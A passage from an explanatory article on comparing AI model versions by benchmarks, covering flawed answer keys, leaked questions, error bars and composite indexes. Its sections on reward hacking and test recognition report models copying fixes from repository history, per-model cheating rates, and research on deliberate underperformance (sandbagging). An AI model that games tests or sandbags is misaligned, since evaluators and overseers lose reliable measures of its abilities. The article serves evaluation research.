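Errors like these can distort a comparison even if the ranking doesn't change. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 problems have wrong answer keys, and an older version can solve 30% of those problems and 30% of the rest, while a newer one can solve 60% of each. With the wrong keys, they score 18% and 36%, a gain of 18 points. With the right keys, they score 30% and 60%, a gain of 30. Comparing the older version's score from before the correction with the newer one's from after it gives a gain of 42 points, larger than the gain on either version of the test.

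OpenAI's 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and the 87% for Fable 5 aren't directly comparable, because the first score predates the correction of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI has rerun some earlier models on the corrected problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, and comparisons should use those scores. If a developer has withdrawn a model, its old score is comparable only with other old scores.

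### Code tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code fix by running hidden tests that came with the original human fix. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for a task in the Python tool pylint load a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that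 uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also check repairs of two others.

The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more, because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

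OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% are unsolvable. Comparing two versions can still be informative because both face the same broken tasks. But scores level off well below 100%, and evaluators who don't know this may mistake the ceiling for a slowdown in progress.

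Automatic tests can be too lenient as well. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, whether they would accept fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grader, and they would have rejected many (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 tasks. Even so, a rise in the SWE-bench score probably overstates the rise in code that a project could use.

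### Questions kept because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong. This rule favors questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submitted questions had a wrong key, that would be 3,500 questions. The models would have been marked wrong on nearly all of them, and these questions would make up more than a quarter of the 13,000 that passed the filter.

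Human experts then reviewed the questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own software and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and got an error rate of 18%.

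The two estimates differ partly because experts can reasonably disagree about questions at the edge of a field. Either error rate is high enough to matter for scores near the top of the scale. It would also make a very high score in these subjects suspicious, because a knowledgeable model that has not seen the answer key should disagree with it on the faulty questions.

### Flagging suspect questions and reviewing whole benchmarks

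Having experts recheck every question is slow and expensive. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong that uses statistics to narrow the search to questions on which unusually many models fail. A language model then assesses each one and explains what may be wrong with it, and a person makes the decision. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed (its precision), but this figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions it missed. The method is also likely to miss questions that models get right for the wrong reason, since it looks for failures.

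In one benchmark, the answer key was "$5" and the grading software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the questions were revised, but on FrontierMath the corrections hardly changed the ranking. One possible reason is that a wrong answer key takes the same point from every model that solves the problem, while a formatting fault can lower one model's score much more than another's.

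In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which grades existing benchmarks as Verified or Flawed, or reports that there isn't enough information to decide. Stewart reports that, in that month's new reviews, one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed, and four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Some of this information may be missing because benchmarks keep their questions secret to prevent leaks, which also makes them hard for outsiders to review.

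In July, Epoch AI also hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine Epoch AI's own EBR-bench. In this benchmark, a model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, and only the last two games count, so the score should show whether the model learns from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the auditors checked whether the tasks were sound and, separately, whether the benchmark measured learning. They praised the tasks and found a software bug, which Epoch AI fixed. But they thought the settings for notes and memory held the models back, so the benchmark might understate how well they learn. Epoch AI accepted these points but declined most of the suggested changes because it wants to know how models perform without much help. Generality Labs gave no verdict of Verified or Flawed because it didn't yet have a standard review format.

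### Leaked questions

Contamination is a particular problem when comparing versions, because the newer one has usually been trained on a later copy of the web. An old benchmark's questions and solutions have had more time to be posted and discussed there, so part of the newer version's gain may come from remembering answers.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tested whether models had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to get the other model to produce details it could only know from training, and another model judged how much it produced. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 could have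 given the answers away, so OpenAI used a further judge to check for this in the strongest cases.

Faulty tasks helped reveal leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the setting.

More recent scores raise the same suspicion. Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, which means it failed about 15 of the 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's auditors found faulty. The model may have learned the fixes in training, or it may be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done. The auditors may also have been too strict.

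Questioning a model about a benchmark shows that it has seen the material, but not how much that raised its score. To find out, evaluators compare its scores on the old questions with its scores on questions it can't have seen.

Evaluators can check for contamination by having people write parallel questions, meaning new ones of the same type and difficulty. Suppose a new version scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the parallel ones. The parallel questions may be harder, so the evaluator also tests an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If that model scores 60% on the old questions and 58% on the parallel ones, the parallel questions are about 2 points harder, and roughly 8 points of the new version's 10-point drop probably come from contamination.

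Another option is to use a test released after the model was trained, such as this year's mathematics contest. Epoch AI did this with a strategy video game. It first had models play Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest difficulty. Epoch AI then tried the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35%.

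This doesn't rule out that knowing the original game helped Astra, because the sequel is easier at its hardest setting. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. But if Astra had relied entirely on what it had read about the original, it should have done badly at the sequel.

Evaluators can also compare scores on questions the developer could see with scores on hidden ones, as Epoch AI did for GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

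Preventing leaks is easier than measuring their effect. OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and adding canary strings, unique markers that developers can search for when they filter their training data. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before reading its test logs, to keep out bots that collect text for training. These measures only work for tests that haven't already spread, and canary strings also depend on developers' cooperation.

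### Answers copied during the test

A model with tools can look up an answer it never saw in training. The software projects in SWE-bench keep a history of every change, which may include the human-written fix. Epoch AI deletes all history from after the bug was reported and blocks network access. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

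In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how much looking up existing fixes raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor built an agent to read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's runs. The agent found that the model had retrieved the fix from the repository's history or the web in 63% of successful runs. When Cursor closed off the history, restricted internet access and reran the test, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

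About 55 of the original 87.1 points (63%) came from runs in which the model had retrieved the fix, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without help. Marking all the copied answers wrong would have given a score of about 32%, which is far too low. Rerunning the test with the loophole closed gives a better estimate, though it costs more. Cursor also sells its own coding model, but that model's score fell by a similar amount, so Cursor doesn't seem to have singled out a competitor.

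### Reward hacking and how to score it

Copying a published fix is one form of reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task. Other forms include interfering with the software that grades the answer, or producing something useless that passes the automatic check. Evaluators look for reward hacking by reading the records of a model's actions, usually with another model to flag suspicious cases. They then close the loophole and run the test again.

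METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of cheating can affect a result. The model's estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these estimates robust.

None of the available ways to score a cheated run is fully satisfactory:

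- Counting it as a failure gives an estimate that is probably too low, because the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly.
- Counting it as a success gives credit for work that the model didn't do.
- Leaving it out is a compromise, but models may cheat most often on the tasks they find hardest, and the tasks that remain would then be easier than the original set.

An evaluator comparing two versions should use the same rule to score cheating in both, and publish the results under more than one rule. If the older version rarely cheated, its estimates will be similar under every rule, and the measured gain will depend almost entirely on how the evaluator scores the newer version's cheating.

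Gray Swan, an AI security testing startup, published reward-hacking rates for many models in late 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays TechCrunch's coverage, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia.

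These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios. They don't imply that Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 62.8% of the questions in an ordinary benchmark, since many benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams without tools, leave little opportunity to cheat. But when cheating rates differ this much between models, raw scores on a test with a loophole may depend more on which model exploits it than on which is more capable. A new version that cheats less than its predecessor could score lower despite being better at the task.

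### A legal move that broke a benchmark

It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience on EBR-bench, its new board-game benchmark. In September, GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped after it worked out how to use one card to get around much of the planning the game normally requires, such as managing fatigue and travelling efficiently.

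The card is part of the game, and the best of the human players Epoch AI paid to set a baseline also used it. Epoch AI accepted that this was a legitimate approach but banned the card on September 22, because it wanted to measure learning in general and not whether a model could find a single trick. It reran Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card. Older models keep their earlier scores. Epoch AI had found that the ban made no significant difference to several strong models other than Astra.

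The ban is defensible, since a game with one dominant move is a poor test of anything else. But discovering that move through repeated play is a kind of learning, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The ban also makes the human baseline less useful, because the best human score came from a game that still had the card. Epoch AI plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as a side experiment, which will show whether later versions find the move.

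By then, less than three months after its launch, the benchmark was using its fourth set of methods. An earlier change had replaced the average score over the last games with the better score of the final two. This raises scores for any model whose results vary, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 worked on the task with the undescribed setting, its reasoning included a statement that hidden tests would check the new behavior. This is unsurprising because a small, self-contained repair job looks a lot like the benchmark tasks discussed online.

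A model that recognises a test might cheat less because it expects someone to check its work, in which case Gray Swan's rates would be lower than those in everyday use. It might also perform below its ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, includes research showing that people can program models to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. That research does not show that any released model does this.

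Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but many developers provide only a summary of the reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can also rewrite the tasks to look like ordinary work and compare the scores. A clear difference suggests that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Matching scores are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the rewritten tasks may still look like a test.

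On tests of reading or mathematics, recognizing the test probably matters most when the model also remembers the answers. The risk that a model will deliberately underperform is greater on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, where a low score can make the model easier to release. If a new version scores no better at hacking than the last one, evaluators should therefore check how both versions behave when the task doesn't look like a test.

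## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Two equally capable versions can get different scores on a sound test, even under identical conditions. The benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and those may happen to suit one version better. Models also answer the same question differently from run to run. Before concluding that the newer version is more capable, an evaluator has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

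### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. A model's score is an estimate of *p*, the share of the whole pool it would answer correctly. The standard error measures how much that estimate typically varies by chance.

To derive it, give each right answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0. The average is *p*, so a right answer lies 1−*p* above the average and a wrong one lies *p* below it. The average squared distance, called the variance, is *p*(1−*p*)² + (1−*p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1−*p*). Variances of independent answers add up, so the total over *n* questions has a variance of *np*(1−*p*). The score is that total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

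SE = √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model gets 85% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 points. Scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, which is about 5 points in this case. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

If an evaluator tests two such models separately, the variances of their scores add, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because equally good models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, the threshold is about 7 points, or 14 questions.

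The top GPQA Diamond scores are much closer together than that, so the order of the models is not evidence of which is better. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. The gap between first and second is half a question. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning effort (96.3%) above the same model at "max" (96.1%).

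### Comparing answers question by question

The 3.6-point figure applies when the two models answer different sets of questions, one of which might be easier. Evaluators normally give both versions the same questions, so they can compare the two answers to each question in a paired comparison.

Suppose the newer version gets 14 GPQA Diamond questions right that the older one misses, and the older one gets 6 right that the newer one misses. On the other 178, both are right or both are wrong. The newer version leads by 8 questions, or 4.0 percentage points. The standard error of this lead can be found by scoring each question +1 if only the newer version got it right, −1 if only the older one did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 20/198 minus the square of their average, or 0.099. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.2 points.

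The gap is 1.8 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. An analysis that treated the models as having taken separate tests would have put the gap at only 1.1 standard errors.

With so few disagreements, a simpler check is to treat them as coin tosses. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 questions would be equally likely to go either way. Twenty tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. They split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, which would count as significant at the usual 5% threshold. Since a single question can change whether the result is significant, the threshold is better treated as a rough guide.

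Paired comparison works because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. On GPQA Diamond, this rule of thumb gives 2.5 points, close to the 2.2 in the example. Readers can use it when they have only the published totals. An exact calculation requires the results for every question, which are in Epoch AI's logs but usually missing from launch announcements.

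### What repeating the test fixes

Averaging scores over several runs of the same test reduces the variation between runs, but not the chance variation from which questions the benchmark contains. Miller works through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions a model never gets right to questions it always does. Two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models, which in this case would achieve nearly all of the possible reduction.

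Miller also calculates the smallest gap an evaluator would detect 80% of the time on a 198-question test. With one run per model it is 13.2 points, and with ten runs it is 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,000 questions, even if each model's answers never varied between runs. These figures assume a test of medium difficulty, and smaller gaps are detectable when scores are near the top of the scale.

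Treating 16 runs of 198 questions as 3,168 separate questions would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is far too small. Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. Epoch AI's main graph shows one standard error on each side of the score, so the 95% range is about twice as wide as the bars.

Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes its runs agree but doesn't make the test more precise. A question the model got right 60% of the time may now be answered correctly every time, and one it got right 40% of the time may now be answered wrongly every time. Scores then vary more from question to question, and in one of Miller's examples this triples the variance due to the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found the same total noise at a low and a high temperature.

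The error bars a comparison needs depend on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US government's NIST. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and enough repeated runs can measure it precisely. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, so its error bars must also allow for the choice of questions. According to NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a new version is better at science is usually about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider error bars.

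Keller and colleagues used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model of question difficulty can narrow the error bars. The method needs more assumptions about the data, which evaluators have to check.

Comparing a model with itself is a good check on the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, using two samples from the same model. If an evaluator's method often finds a "significant" difference between such samples, it underestimates the noise.

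### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or repeat a problem with different numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of the questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while a calculation that allowed for questions sharing a passage gave 1.34, about three times as large.

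Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. A score from 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. By a standard formula, grouping questions multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (*m*−1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so with ten problems per template the variance is about 7.7 times as large, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

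Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, although its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. Qiu found that projects typically account for 3–4% of the variation in results. Evaluators who run only 40 tasks to save money should still spread them across projects, because scores varied by 7.1 points when the 40 tasks were chosen at random and by 9.0 when 20 came from each of two projects.

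When the same language model marks every question, it may also be too strict or too lenient throughout, and adding more questions doesn't average this out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) corrected standard errors for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt in two applications, on safety and political ideology. The uncorrected standard errors were 53–70% smaller. This bias probably matters less for exams with exact answers, because the judge has less room for interpretation.

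### Small tests move in steps

FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 it keeps private, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41.

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving six of the 48 problems then in the private set, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that the lead was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro also solved six problems in a second run on Epoch AI's own harness, and eight different problems across both runs. Two runs with the same score can therefore differ considerably in which problems they solve.

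The usual formula also works badly on small tests. For a score of 40 out of 41, it gives a 95% range of about 93% to 102%, and for a perfect score it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found the formula's ranges too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%. For 40 out of 41, it runs from about 87% to just under 100%.

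Once several models can solve some of the problems, a small test of very hard problems needs the same statistics as any other test. Some people think the difficulty makes up for the small sample, because a model can't guess the answers. Wang accepts this for a famous open problem, where one solution would be impressive on its own.

### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Epoch AI checked whether developers' published GPQA Diamond scores differed from the scores in its own reruns by more than chance would explain. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

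| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
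| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is larger than one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It pointed out that a developer could inflate a score by having the model answer many times and submitting the most common answer, but found no evidence of this.

The study rules out large exaggerations for these models, but it could easily have missed small ones, because the test would flag a published score only if it was at least 4 to 6 points off. The standard errors also include chance variation from the choice of questions, which largely cancels out because both scores in each comparison came from the same 198 questions. A stricter test would have compared the gaps with the variation between runs alone.

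Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Mistral is excluded because it had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that the company endorsed. If developers' scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a consistent difference. If the difference is real, developers may be better at finding settings that suit their own models. Either way, comparing a developer's score for a new version with an independent score for the old one may overstate the gain by about a point.

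Epoch AI's sample also leaves out the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it included only one model per developer and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1. The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unexplained, and at more than three standard errors it is far too large to be due to chance.

### Picking the best of many benchmarks

With a 5% significance threshold, equally good models will sometimes appear to differ, and the chance of this grows with the number of comparisons. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons came out significant 19% of the time.

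Developers face the same problem when they test one new version on many benchmarks. If the new version is no better than the old one, 20 independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant gain. A launch post that reported only that gain would be accurate but misleading. The gain would also probably shrink if the test were repeated with fresh questions, because the developer selected a result that was partly luck.

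The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 benchmarks, a gain has to exceed about three standard errors instead of two. Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before the correction and three after it. The correction is strict, so it can miss real differences.

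Outsiders can't correct for multiple tests unless they know how many the developer ran. A third-party evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing its tests before it sees any scores and publishing every result, including those where the new version did worse. Trying several prompts, harnesses or reasoning-effort settings and reporting the best result is the same kind of selection, even on a single benchmark.

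### Whether the gain matters

With enough questions, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. For models that score around 90%, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a gain of 0.6 points would pass the usual threshold. That gain is six more correct answers per thousand questions, which few users would notice.

The 14 to 6 result on GPQA Diamond has a 95% range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 8.4. The newer version may be no better or much better, so it would be wrong to describe this as "no difference".

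Evaluators can handle both cases by deciding in advance how large a gain has to be to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits before testing. If the limit is 3 points, the MMLU-Pro gain is real but too small to matter, because its whole range lies below 3. The GPQA Diamond result is undecided, and the evaluator needs more questions.

NIST has also begun to write guidance on such choices. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers defining an evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton argued that accuracy is necessary but insufficient. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and measured the models' reliability in twelve ways. They called their findings preliminary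 but consistent with a growing number of reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. If both score 50%, one might answer the same half of the questions correctly every time, while the other has a 50% chance on each question. A user can learn which questions to trust the first model with, but not the second.

Repeated runs can also show what kind of gain a new version has made. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath's first three tiers 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once across all 32. A later version could score 46% in a single run just by reliably solving the problems that GPT-5 solved only occasionally. That would be valuable to users, but it would be a different kind of progress from solving problems that no earlier model had solved.

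## Combining many tests into one number

A new version rarely improves on everything. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but about 45 rating points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Whether Astra is the more capable model overall depends on how much each result should count. Several organisations make this judgement for their readers by publishing one number per model, either an average of its scores or an estimate from a statistical model. Changing either method can alter the measured gain between two versions even though neither version has changed.

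### Plain averages

The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) AI Dashboard uses the simplest method, a plain average of each model's scores. At launch in late 2025, its text and vision indexes had five tests each and its risk index had six.

When an index averages five tests equally, a ten-point gain on any one of them raises the index by two points. Counting ten points on adventure games the same as ten points on coding is a convention. Equal weights do, however, make the index easy to recompute and avoid the suspicion that CAIS chose weights to favor a particular model.

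Tests with equal weights don't necessarily have equal influence. If most models score between 70% and 80% on a coding test but between 10% and 60% on a puzzle test, the puzzle scores will largely determine the ranking.

The risk index averages these six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score is safer:

- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test measures how much a model helps with biology questions that have both medical and dangerous uses.
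- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards.
- A version of Humanity's Last Exam compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.
- MASK tests how easily pressure gets a model to give answers it knows to be false.
- Machiavelli looks for deception and exploitation in text-based scenarios.
- TextQuests Harm counts harmful actions in adventure games.

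Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score at launch, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which led both capability indexes, ranked ninth on risk. Risk and capability indexes can still overlap, because a model that answers more exam questions correctly while stating the same confidence will look less overconfident, so its risk score can improve just because it knows more. An average of 33.6 could come from moderate results on all six tests or from very bad results on two of them, and these would call for different precautions.

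### When scores are missing

An average is only comparable between models that took the same tests. In this invented example, model A beats model B by 5 points on every test:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% |
| Average of all five | 52% | 47% |
| Average of tests 1–3 | 70% | 65% |

Suppose nobody has run model B on tests 4 and 5. If the software skips the empty cells, B's average is 65% and A's is 52%, so the weaker model leads by 13 points. Counting the missing scores as zero gives B 39%, which is too low. Comparing the models on the three tests they share correctly puts A ahead by 5 points, but it discards two of A's results. With many models, there may be no test that all of them took.

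The same thing happens when an index drops tests. If its makers removed tests 4 and 5 for everyone, model A's average would rise from 52% to 70%. Comparing an old version's five-test average with a new version's three-test average would show a large gain even if the two versions were equally good. A published average therefore needs a dated list of the tests it includes.

Scores are rarely missing at random. Hard tests for agents cost more to run, developers may leave out a poor result, and evaluators can't test a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Ignoring missing scores therefore tends to make models with incomplete records look better than they are.

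### One gain, three sizes

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average, and in September 2026 it changed the tests and their weights twice within days of a major launch. On September 3, it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 (quoted in Willison, 2026, a software developer's blog). In version 4.2, released on September 4, Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was second, 4 points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, released on September 7, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 and Sol scored 47.

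Astra's measured gain over Sol went from 0 to 4 to 6 points in less than a week. Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 in the same period because the new tests were harder, so a lower index score doesn't mean a model got worse.

Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had been planning the changes for months as part of version 5 and had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent launches. It released some of them early because models were improving so quickly. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated. A saturated test adds almost the same amount to every strong model's average, so it narrows the gaps between them. Version 4.2 also added GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, and AA-Briefcase, in which a model works on simulated multi-week business projects. It doubled the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers to 40%, to make the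 index harder to game. Version 4.3 raised this to 45%, according to Artificial Analysis, with a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a private set of office-automation tasks.

Critics complained about the timing of the revision. They said that the old index had embarrassed Artificial Analysis by ranking Astra level with Sol, when Astra was clearly better according to users and other benchmarks, and that the company had changed the index until it produced the expected ranking. One critic suggested revising the index on a fixed schedule, so that the timing couldn't depend on whether the latest results looked wrong.

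In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests in its index, removed one and shifted the weights towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that mark the answers, which raised scores slightly. The individual changes are easy to defend, but critics of the revisions have a point. An evaluator who revises an index only after a surprising result will correct errors in one direction more often than in the other, and Artificial Analysis revises its index often enough for this to matter. It could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing the old and new versions side by side for a few months.

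The published component scores show where Astra's 6 points came from. Each component adds its weight multiplied by the difference between the two models:

| Component in version 4.3 | Weight | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Adds to Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 8% | 49% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 39.9% | 59.1% | 1.9 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 60% | 68.5% | 0.4 points |
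| GDP.pdf | 10% | 27% | 31% | 0.4 points |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | – | 4 points higher | 0.4 points |

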